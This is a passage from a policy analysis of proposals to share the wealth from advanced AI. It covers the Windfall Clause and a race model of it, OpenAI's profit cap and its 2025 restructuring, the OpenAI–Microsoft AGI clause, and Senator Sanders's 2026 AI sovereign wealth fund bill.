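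Very cheap AI would distort GWP in the other direction. GWP counts goods and services at their market prices, so medical advice that costs almost nothing adds almost nothing to it, even if it cures many people. When GWP understates output, a company's profits are larger relative to it, and the company's payment rises.

The company would then have a strong interest in how statisticians measure gross world product (GWP). Suppose official GWP is $100 trillion, and a new method that includes the value of free services raises it to $300 trillion. A profit of $3 trillion falls from 3% of GWP to 1%, and the payment falls from $409 billion to $27 billion, although the company is as rich as before.

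O'Keefe and colleagues expect that naming an expert body in advance would make costly disputes over GWP unlikely. This settles who measures GWP, but not what happens if the body changes its method. The contract could freeze the method in use at signing, which might be badly out of date by the time it mattered. Or it could let an independent panel decide which revisions count.

### AI that belongs to a state or to nobody

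The proposal defines a firm broadly enough to include nations, universities and groups of researchers, but its formula only works for businesses. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that other owners would need a unit other than profit, but they do not choose one. A government could use AI to run its army, tax offices and factories without ever reporting pre-tax income. If a government nationalised a company that had signed, payment might depend on whether it chose to honour the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that other countries would object to losing their share, making nationalisation less attractive.

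AI might also have no effective owner, for example if anyone could copy and run the best models for free. Competition could then leave AI developers with little profit, and the gains might go to users or to the owners of scarce chips, land and electricity. Few of those owners would have signed the clause, and perhaps none would reach 1% of GWP. The clause might therefore collect nothing, which would be harmless if the gains went mostly to ordinary users, but not if they went to a small class of landowners, whose concentrated wealth is the kind the clause was meant to share.

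O'Keefe and colleagues propose an outside interpreter only for taxes. A government might tax the windfall heavily, leaving the company to pay twice. They think a well-designed global tax should replace the clause but a poor national one should not, and they expect this distinction to be very difficult to write into the contract. They recommend letting a company petition for release and suggest that an independent international body rule on such requests. The same body could also decide whether cheap computing power counts as profit, whether a spun-off company inherits the obligation, and which version of GWP applies.

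### Would rival companies sign?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies whether competing developers would join the pledge and whether it would make them more careful. The paper adapts an existing model of an AI race. Each firm chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the firm wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, every firm gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so losing is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

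When the firms know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead over the nearest rival divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster.

A windfall clause makes the winner give a fraction *τ* of the prize to good causes. Let *d* measure how much the firms dislike this, from 0 if donating is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. Losers also get some satisfaction from the donation, so they mind losing less. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). In the same example, a pledge of half the prize with *d* at 0.2 cuts enmity from 0.5 to 0.28 and raises safety from 0.4 to 0.72. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, because the lower chance of disaster outweighs the value lost by donating.

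Under the illustrative schedule, a company with profits equal to 5% of gross world product would donate 16% of them, much less than half. In this example, that would raise safety only to 0.46.

In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues find that two evenly matched firms that don't yet know which is ahead would agree to give away the entire prize if *d* were no more than about 0.4. The range of acceptable clauses widens as more competitors, closer capabilities or higher enmity make the race more dangerous. Firms often have an even stronger reason to join once they know their positions. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would have no incentive to abandon an early pledge midway through the race.

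That conclusion seems too strong. A firm with a large enough lead already chooses full safety without the clause, so it gains nothing by joining and loses any pledged profits it would rather have kept. With the paper's typical values for two firms, the leader is in this position about 56% of the time. Such a leader would prefer to withdraw, so the clause would need an enforcer.

The model also assumes that the winner pays what it pledged and that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster. It treats the prize as a known quantity that firms can divide, so it doesn't help define profits.

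### Too powerful to sue, and too late to help

In the Collective Intelligence Project essay *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning warn that a company rich enough to trigger the clause might overturn, evade or ignore its commitment. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the same danger, including that the company might bribe or threaten judges. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court.

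These measures would help against a company that fought its obligations in court, but probably not against one that no longer feared any government. In a short conference version of *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) concede that the clause alone probably cannot deal with a firm that deliberately flouts its obligations. A perfect AI enforcer would remove that danger, but a firm could still use lawful means to reduce its payment.

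Huang and Manning mainly object that the clause starts to matter only after one company has gained extraordinary wealth, and with it political power. They would rather spread opportunities earlier, through wider ownership of AI companies, shared computing power and tools that help workers do more. They also doubt that governments would let any company grow so large. The revenue of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, peaked at about 0.4% of world GDP in the 1970s, and the company was later broken up. Britain eventually nationalised the East India Company. If governments broke up or nationalised an AI company, they would create one of the two situations that the clause handles worst.

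The essay understates what the clause would collect. It says that a company with profits equal to 10% of world GDP would donate about 1.81% of those profits, but 1.81% is the donation as a share of world GDP. The company would donate about 18% of its profits.

A lower threshold would partly answer the objection. If the 20% rate began at 0.1% of GWP, a company earning 0.5% of GWP would owe 16% of its profits instead of 0.8%. But companies would be harder to persuade, because they would be more likely to have to pay. The two approaches are compatible, since O'Keefe and colleagues present the clause as one measure among several, including taxes, and Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may still be necessary.

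### The clause and the Windfall Trust by 2026

The original proposal and the later accounts by the Collective Intelligence Project and the Future of Life Institute don't name any company that has signed a Windfall Clause. Anthropic's 2026 pledge is a different kind of commitment because it promises a percentage of the company's shares and has no profit threshold tied to GWP.

One of the three sketched distributors has become an organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes research into the legal structure, investment rules, governance and payments of a fund belonging to all of humanity. As of late 2024, the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. The 2020 sketch made every living person an equal beneficiary, but the institute planned to start with the most economically vulnerable and build towards a minimum income for everyone. The Foresight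 Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a recorded talk by Anna Yelizarova, also puts the poorest first.

By May 2026 the trust was a working nonprofit, but its public activity seems to have been mostly publishing. Deric Cheng, who writes its newsletter, describes it as helping society through "the AI economic transition" with articles, a regular newsletter and essays by specialists. He doesn't mention pledged profits or payments to beneficiaries in that description.

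## OpenAI's profit cap and its contractual definition of AGI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and promised the rest to the nonprofit. This limit was simpler than the Windfall Clause, which was proposed a year later. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as writing that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

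In the same year, OpenAI agreed to license technology to Microsoft, but only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI wrote both the profit cap and this exclusion for a world transformed by AI. By April 2026, it had negotiated both away before either had taken effect.

### How the cap divided the money

An investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive up to $1 billion. Once every investor had reached its cap, the nonprofit would receive all further profit. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine estimated that all investors' caps totaled about $272 billion.

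A cap on investors' returns avoids some of the difficulties of a threshold tied to world output. OpenAI knew how much each investor had put in, so nobody had to measure the world economy to determine when the nonprofit should start receiving money. But a cap does not set a date for paying those returns. If OpenAI had reinvested its profits for 30 years, the investors would have had to wait, and the nonprofit, which was to be paid last, would have waited longer.

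OpenAI later loosened the limit, reportedly letting the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the cap would reach about 250 times the original stake by 2030 and about 1,540 times by 2040, when the investor with $10 million at stake could receive $15.4 billion. Investors who were below the cap in 2025 would never reach it if their stakes grew more slowly than the cap, for example by 15% a year.

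### Altman's case for removing the cap

In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would remove the profit caps and that everyone would own ordinary stock instead. In a passage quoted in Obsolete, he wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many successful AGI companies.

Critics answered that removing the caps helps investors only if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is when the nonprofit was supposed to receive the profits above the caps. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, investors never reach their caps and lose nothing by keeping them. As Obsolete points out, investors had little reason to fight for the change unless they saw a real chance of enormous profits.

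Altman's premise does support changing the cap. Suppose ten AI companies succeed and the investors in each earn 50 times their money. The investors together have made a vast fortune, yet no company has reached a 100-times cap, so no nonprofit has received anything. That would be a reason to lower the cap or apply it to the whole industry, but it does not explain why OpenAI abolished it.

OpenAI also argued that it needed the money, telling California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. According to Obsolete, investors approved the restructuring in return for the end of the caps. Their approval spared OpenAI from having to repay $26.6 billion, and SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment. The economist Luigi Zingales replied that a cap of 100 times did not really constrain fundraising. But investors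 would not have asked for an end to the caps if they saw no value in the chance of exceeding them, and the nonprofit gave up whatever that chance was worth.

### What the nonprofit received in exchange

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the for-profit became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. A public benefit corporation must pursue a stated mission and consider interests besides those of its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the stock, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later under certain conditions. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. A month earlier, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, had promised only that the foundation's stake would exceed $100 billion.

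The table compares the nonprofit's claim before and after the exchange, using Levine's estimate of the total cap and leaving out the warrant. The highest value comes from Obsolete, which combined the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth with his assumptions about OpenAI's share of it.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's claim with investors capped at $272 billion | Nonprofit's claim with 26% of the stock |
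|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

The old claim is worth more than the new stake once the company's value exceeds about $370 billion. At a value of $30.9 trillion, the old claim is worth 99% of the company.

This comparison is simplified because it treats the company's value as one sum to divide, whereas the caps applied to profits paid out over many years. It also takes the total cap as fixed and ignores dilution, the fall in the foundation's percentage each time the company issues shares to someone else. Finally, it assumes that the whole company was worth $500 billion in 2025. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, put the figure well above that once the nonprofit's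 own interests were included.

The $500 billion row probably understates what the old claim was worth in 2025, because nobody knew how large the company would become. If it had a 6.25% chance of reaching $5 trillion and would otherwise be worth $200 billion, its average value would be $500 billion, and a 26% stake would be worth $130 billion on average. The old claim would pay nothing if the company were worth $200 billion and $4.73 trillion if it reached $5 trillion, for an average of about $296 billion. With these two outcomes, the old claim is worth more on average than the stake whenever the chance of reaching $5 trillion is above about 1.5%.

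The reported 20% annual increase in the cap would have made the nonprofit's old claim less valuable. If it applied to the whole $272 billion, the total cap would reach about $4.2 trillion by 2040. If the company were worth $5 trillion that year, the nonprofit would get only $0.8 trillion, less than it would get from 26% of the stock. The increase would therefore have removed most of the nonprofit's claim on a $5 trillion company before the 2025 exchange. If the company were worth $30.9 trillion, the nonprofit would still have received $26.7 trillion under the old cap, more than three times the value of its new stake.

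The exchange did give the foundation some advantages that the cap had not. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". The foundation owns the same kind of stock as everyone else, so the other shareholders cannot receive a dividend unless it receives its share. Under the cap, investors were paid first, and managers could have spent much of the surplus before any of it reached the nonprofit. These advantages are largest if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but they compensate much less for the loss of a claim on nearly everything above $272 billion.

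### A warrant of unpublished size

The warrant is the only part of the new arrangement designed for an extreme outcome. According to OpenAI's outline, the foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, with more equity the further the price exceeds a set level at that point. OpenAI has not published the number of shares, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted at the time.

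A tenfold rise over 15 years means growth of 16.6% a year. But the trigger depends on the share price, which can rise more slowly than the company's value. Suppose the company grows from $500 billion to $8 trillion while doubling its number of shares. Its value would rise sixteenfold but its share price only eightfold, so the warrant would pay nothing. Large dividends would also hold down the share price, although the foundation would receive its part of them.

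The date also matters, because on OpenAI's description the foundation would receive no extra shares if the price stood at 20 times its starting level in year ten but nine times in year fifteen. Unless the full terms adjust for inflation, the trigger is set in nominal dollars. If AI drove most prices down by 90%, a company with an unchanged share price could buy ten times as much as before, but that gain would not count toward the trigger.

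Obsolete relays a report in The Information that the foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" at a company value of $5 trillion. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's description, since $5 trillion is exactly ten times the 2025 value and dilution would leave the share price below the trigger. Perhaps the trigger price is lower than the description suggests. At $5 trillion, even an extra $500 billion would bring the foundation's total to only $1.8 trillion, compared with $4.73 trillion under the original cap.

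A public share sale would probably reveal the size of the warrant, because companies normally have to describe such rights in the prospectus. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft in June 2026 but had not decided on a date for the sale (Axios, *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published a prospectus, and the size of the warrant remained undisclosed.

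EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that at the end of 2025 the foundation's equity was worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion. Those rights are presumably the warrant, but their value depends on both the number of shares and the assumed odds of a tenfold rise, so neither can be worked out from it alone. The article also put the foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, or roughly 0.025% of its holdings. The foundation has announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against AI risks, but the size of its holdings does not determine how quickly others benefit from them.

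### Who could enforce the promise

Humanity as a whole cannot sue to enforce OpenAI's promise to benefit it. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Either attorney general could have gone to court to block the restructuring, but after months of negotiation both agreed, on conditions, not to object.

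Most of the conditions concern control and safety:

- The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A foundation committee can halt the release of a model.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in its special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

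The California Attorney General (2025) signed these terms with OpenAI in a memorandum. Both parties must agree to end it, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. The memorandum is more durable than the profit cap it helped to replace, but it protects a different promise. It relies on OpenAI's statement that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, and it doesn't mention the 26% stake or the warrant. The events that require notice don't include the foundation selling its ordinary shares or a change to the warrant, although general charity law still covers the foundation's assets.

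One condition requires the company to supply the foundation, free of charge, with the research, AI models and staff that the foundation reasonably needs. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the memorandum lets the foundation's board decide. This is unusually favourable to the recipient on paper, but when the deal closed, all but one of the foundation's board members also sat on the company's board, so almost the same people would be on both sides of the disagreement. A second director had to leave the company's board within a year. The memorandum requires those who remain on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, given by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

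The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Altman offered some evidence to the contrary when he explained the delayed share sale to Fortune, defending the complicated structure as a way to make decisions that are not obviously in shareholders' interest. However, delaying a share sale costs shareholders much less than giving up most of a company.

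An attorney general may represent all of humanity but is elected by the voters of one American state. The California memorandum opens with OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue, and its first numbered term keeps the company's headquarters in California. According to Obsolete, OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave the state if it did not get its way, while Altman said publicly that it had made no such threat to the attorney general. People in other countries had as large a stake in the cap as Californians did, but none of these officials answered to them.

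Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI, sued to enforce its original purpose, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit's work into a for-profit business. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland found that he had missed the three-year limit for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, so neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. A related claim against Microsoft, over a $10 billion investment in 2023, failed for the same reason, according to the Daily Journal. Before trial, the judge had refused to dismiss the case over the time limit, because Musk's account of events put his claims within the three years.

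A short time limit on lawsuits poorly suits a promise about wealth that may take decades to appear. A challenger who sues at the first small change can prove little loss, while one who waits for the wealth may find that the period ended long ago. A similar limit would protect a Windfall Clause pledge from late shareholder lawsuits, but in Musk's case it protected a change to a promise. Drafters could reduce the problem by stating that the period for challenging an amendment starts only when the amendment first lowers a payment.

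### A contract that depended on AGI

Under the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial licence would not cover AGI once OpenAI reached it. The clause shared no wealth with the public, which could have gained only indirectly, if the nonprofit had used its freedom from Microsoft well. But it is a rare case of two large companies making real money depend on a definition of AGI, and they changed the test repeatedly. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive versions.

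| Version | Test | Who applied it | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work" | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 (reported) | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | Microsoft's access to later technology |
| October 2025 | Contractual definition not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Research rights, exclusivity and revenue payments |
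| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

The first test came from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This describes the event people cared about but not how to measure it. "Most" could refer to hours, tasks, jobs or wages. Price changes cause a less obvious problem. Suppose AI outperforms people at work worth $60 of every $100 in wages, and competition then cuts the price of that work by 99%. At the new prices that work is worth 60 cents, while the work people still do better is worth $40. AI now outperforms people at less than 2% of the work by value, so it no longer meets the definition, because its success lowered the price of the work it does better. Drafters could avoid this by valuing each kind of work at prices from the year of signing.

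OpenAI also had an interest in declaring AGI, since doing so would free it from its partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would very likely have contested the declaration, and a court would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant.

The 2023 agreement reportedly replaced the verbal definition with a profit threshold. According to documents described by The Information, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. Accountants can measure profits far more easily than they can compare people with machines. But the "ability" to earn $100 billion is a forecast, so someone would still have had to choose which prices, costs and number of years to assume.

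A profit test can also wrongly count a system as AGI or wrongly exclude one. If 200 million customers each brought in $50 of profit a year for ten years, an ordinary chatbot would pass. A system that could do every job in the economy might fail if rivals had equally good ones and competition drove prices down to cost. Obsolete puts OpenAI's projected spending in excess of its income at $115 billion through 2029, so a test based on actual profits could have stayed unmet for years, however capable the systems were. By tying the threshold to the investors' maximum return, the parties had in effect replaced a clause that kept the most powerful technology out of a commercial licence with one that let Microsoft keep its access until OpenAI could afford to pay its early investors in full.

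In October 2025 the parties agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so OpenAI could no longer decide the matter alone. The change did not make the definition any clearer to outsiders, and Transformer observed that nobody had explained which definition the panel would use or how it would work.

The parties also reduced the consequences of the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI arrived first. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's rights to research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, reportedly about 20% of revenue, would continue until verification. The new dates gave both companies far more certainty and let Microsoft keep using AGI in its products for years, which the 2019 clause was supposed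 to prevent.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that they had kept the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved. In April they dropped the AGI test. Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Fixed dates and a cap now determine how long the licence and payments last, whether or not AI has transformed the economy.

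A fixed date probably suited both companies better than an argument over what counts as AGI. Microsoft wanted to know how long it could sell products built on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI wanted to work with other cloud providers. A promise to the public is harder to separate from the arrival of AGI, because its purpose is to share the wealth that AGI creates. If a company promised to share its profits "through 2030" and AGI arrived in 2031, the beneficiaries would get none of that wealth.

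Under the Microsoft contract, OpenAI gained from declaring AGI, but a company that had to start paying the public when AGI arrived would gain by not declaring it. A panel that could only verify the company's own declaration might therefore never meet. The beneficiaries, or the panel itself, would need the power to begin an inquiry and access to the company's systems. The 2025 formula of "verified or 2030, whichever comes first" could be adapted to start payments on verification or on a fixed date, so that the company could delay them by disputing the definition only until that date.

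### Amendments agreed among insiders

OpenAI and Microsoft were the only parties to the AGI clause, so they could replace it whenever they agreed, as Moore and Hart's theory predicts. Nobody else lost a payment when they did. The cap was different because the nonprofit held its claim on behalf of people who took no part in the negotiation, and almost all its directors also had duties to the company it was negotiating with. Investors, employees and managers could all gain from ordinary, uncapped stock. The two attorneys general were the only negotiators whose sole role was to protect the public, and they obtained far more on safety and control than on money.

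Even a perfect AI enforcer would not have preserved the cap if its task had been to apply the agreement as amended. It would have enforced a cap of 100 times the original investment in 2019, the rising cap after the reported change, and the nonprofit's 26% stake from October 2025. To preserve the original promise, it would have needed a rule about who may change the terms.

Such a rule might require the consent of a representative who has no role at the company and no financial interest in it. It might also require the representative to compare the old and new terms in the outcomes the old terms were written for. Using the figures above, the representative would ask what the nonprofit would receive if the company were worth $5 trillion or $30.9 trillion, as well as whether $130 billion was a fair price in 2025.

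The representative could have accepted some changes. For example, the foundation could have taken 26% of the company's value up to $5 trillion and 90% of everything above it. It would have had the same $130 billion stake in 2025, with the same protection in modest outcomes. At $30.9 trillion, it would have received about $24.6 trillion instead of $8 trillion. The other shareholders would still have had $6.3 trillion, about 17 times the value of their stakes in 2025. Investors might have refused those terms or paid less for their shares, but their response would have shown how much they thought the cap was worth.

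## The 2026 bill to put half of AI company stock in a public fund

On 18 June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would tax every large AI company half of its stock. Companies would pay in shares, which would go into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a government owns. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, obtained its 26% of OpenAI's stock by negotiation. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, law professors Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), whose framework the bill adopts, call the tax the first AI tax in history.

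The 38-page bill is far more specific than the company pledges of the same year, but it leaves much for officials to decide later.

### Which companies would owe shares

A company would owe the tax once it took in more than $200 million in a year from business "related to" AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure (including chips and servers), AI services or advanced robotics. A company provides AI services if it develops, distributes or sells a model that took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies that would have to pay.

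The definition covers "any corporation or partnership", with no exception for foreign ones. Read literally, it would require the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to issue shares to the US Treasury, which an American court would struggle to enforce. Sanders presumably meant to tax only American companies.

A qualifying company would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would become 13%, and the 5% that Anthropic has pledged to its own fund would become 2.5%.

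Unlike the Windfall Clause, this tax has no brackets. A start-up worth $10 billion would owe nothing on receipts of exactly $200 million, but one more dollar of receipts would cost its owners $5 billion. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the plan "a war on building startups in America" (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill*). A rate that rose gradually with receipts would address much of that complaint.

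The threshold is also a fixed number of dollars. If the price of AI work fell by 99%, a new company doing work worth $10 billion at 2026 prices would take in $100 million and owe nothing.

Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate their AI operations. The AI company could not own or finance any other kind of business, share directors with one, or have an owner in another line of business, so Microsoft would probably have to give up its stake in OpenAI. The separation is meant to give the public half of the AI business without a stake in unrelated businesses, such as retail or film.

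### Fixed terms and delegated decisions

Most terms of the bill combine a rule with a decision that someone makes later.

| Term | Fixed in the text | Left to judgment | Who could narrow the obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes | Over $200 million a year from four activities | What is "related to" them | Treasury, by regulation |
| Models covered | At least 10²⁵ training operations | Yearly adjustment of that number | Treasury, with the Commerce Department |
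| Share | 50% of every class of stock, and of later issues | What counts as stock | Companies, by raising money in other ways |
| Separation | 90 days | Where the AI business ends | Companies and the Federal Trade Commission |
| Payout | 5% of the fund's average market value | Whether to pay, and in cash or services | Congress |
| Use of votes | Seven commissioners, five goals | How to weigh the goals | The commission |

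The Treasury secretary would have to adjust the computing threshold every year so that it stayed equivalent to 10²⁵ operations as training methods improved. If training became three times as efficient each year, an equivalent model would need 1/243 as many operations after five years, and the threshold should fall to about 4 × 10²². A secretary who wanted to spare certain companies could claim that efficiency had improved much less, which would be hard to disprove because efficiency gains differ from task to task.

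A company that thought the threshold was too low could challenge its tax in court. People hoping for payments from the fund probably could not challenge a threshold that was too high, because American courts rarely let one person sue over another's taxes. The Treasury would therefore face legal pressure mainly from companies that wanted a narrower tax.

The bill delegates authority to the Treasury better in its rules against moving abroad than in its computing threshold. An AI company that moved under a foreign parent would still count as American if its former shareholders held more than half of the parent. It would also count if its managers still ran the group mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets or income remained there. A company with substantial business in its new home country would be exempt. The Treasury could change the percentages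 in these tests, but only in ways that bring more companies under the tax. Drafters could limit changes to the computing threshold in the same way, by letting the Treasury lower it but not raise it.

The president would choose the seven commissioners from lists from the leaders of the Senate and the House, and no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. He would have 30 days to nominate someone after receiving a list, but the leaders would have no deadline for submitting one. A Senate majority leader who opposed the fund could leave four of the seven seats empty by not submitting any names.

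The bill penalizes underpaying much more heavily than failing to file. A company that underpaid would owe 60% of its stock instead of 50%, which would give the government a majority of the votes. A company that failed to file a return would owe an extra $1 million, a trivial sum for a company worth billions. The 60% penalty is in a part of the tax code that generally applies only to taxpayers who have filed, so a company might risk less by filing nothing than by filing a false return. A company that filed nothing would still owe the original 50%.

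### Why take shares instead of part of the profits

The Windfall Clause requires someone to define and measure profit. The bill would instead give the fund shares, which are residual claims, so their value rises with whatever the company's owners can expect to receive, without anyone having to define that amount in advance. Reinvesting profits would not shrink the fund's claim, just as it would not shrink a payment based on market capitalisation.

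Private shareholders' efforts to obtain dividends would also help the fund, because the fund, like the OpenAI Foundation, would share in any dividend paid. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, quotes Bearer-Friend and Polcz's point that a company could no longer report large earnings to shareholders and none to tax authorities.

The idea is older than the AI boom. The economist Dean Baker has long proposed that companies give the government non-voting stock in place of corporate income tax. Under his proposal, a company that bought back a tenth of its shares would also buy back a tenth of the government's shares at the same price. In a submission to the Senate Banking Committee, the Center for Economic and Policy Research argued that this system would remove most opportunities for tax avoidance.

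Shares also preserve the public's claim when a company splits up or is sold abroad, changes that can defeat other promises. Under the Windfall Clause, a company with profits equal to 5% of world output would reduce its payment by 95% if it split into ten equal companies. A fund that owned half of the original company would own half of each successor. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (2016), using the drug company Pfizer as an example, pointed out that a foreign buyer would have to pay the government the same price per share as other shareholders.

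### How companies could shrink the fund's claim

The bill would prevent dilution of the fund's stake by also taxing later issues of stock. For every share a company sold to an investor or gave to an employee, it would have to give the fund one for free.

This protection makes new shares a very expensive way to raise money. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it held by the fund, sells $10 billion of new shares. The company is then worth $110 billion, and the fund's stake, still half, is worth $55 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. If the company had borrowed the $10 billion instead, their stake would still be worth $50 billion.

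AI companies need a lot of capital, so they would probably borrow much more. The bill defines a corporation's equity simply as stock. A company could therefore issue a bond that paid its holders a fifth of all profits before shareholders received anything. Selling that bond cheaply to its founders would move part of the fund's wealth to them. The fund's directors could try to block the sale, and tax authorities can sometimes treat disguised stock as stock, but both would have to recognise what the company was doing.

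Forced separation creates a similar opportunity. After a search company spun off its AI unit, the same private shareholders would own all of the search company and half of the AI company. Suppose the AI company then charged the search company $10 billion for services worth $50 billion. The private shareholders would lose $20 billion on their AI shares and gain $40 billion on their search shares, while the fund would lose $20 billion. The ban on shared directors would make this harder to arrange, and the incentive would weaken as the two companies' private shareholders diverged. But regulators would need to judge whether the price was fair, which would bring back the measurement problem that shares were supposed to avoid.

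The definition of an AI business may cause more trouble than either of these tricks. The bill covers companies that make AI models, chips and robots, but much of the profit could go to companies that merely use them. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* suggests that between two and ten highly automated firms might dominate each industry. An insurer staffed entirely by rented AI systems would not develop, distribute or sell any model, so on a narrow reading of the bill it would owe nothing, even if it had taken over the whole insurance market.

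The Treasury could read "related to" more broadly and include the insurer. But if every large company ran on AI, the tax would then take half of nearly all of them, and they would have no non-AI business to separate. A legislature might choose such a tax deliberately, but here a Treasury official would have created it by interpreting two words, and it would be a very different policy from the one Sanders described.

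Alternatively, a bill could take a smaller percentage of the stock of every company above a certain size, without having to define an AI company. The fund would then receive part of the gains from AI wherever they went. It would also take stock from companies that AI had harmed, although their shares would be worth less.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says a 5% dividend could pay "more than $1,000 to everyone in America". The arithmetic is right by a small margin, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for roughly 340 million people. The commission's costs would come out of that $350 billion. Paying it all in cash would leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also lists as uses.

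The $7 trillion figure depends on share prices staying the same after the government took half the votes. Reason argues that the bill would lower them. If they fell by a third, the payment would fall to about $690.

A bigger difficulty is finding the cash. Avi-Yonah notes that AI companies do not typically pay dividends. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, companies together worth $14 trillion would have to distribute $700 billion a year, because half would go to private shareholders. If they distributed 1% of their value instead, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person. Sanders told reporters that the payments would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms were not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

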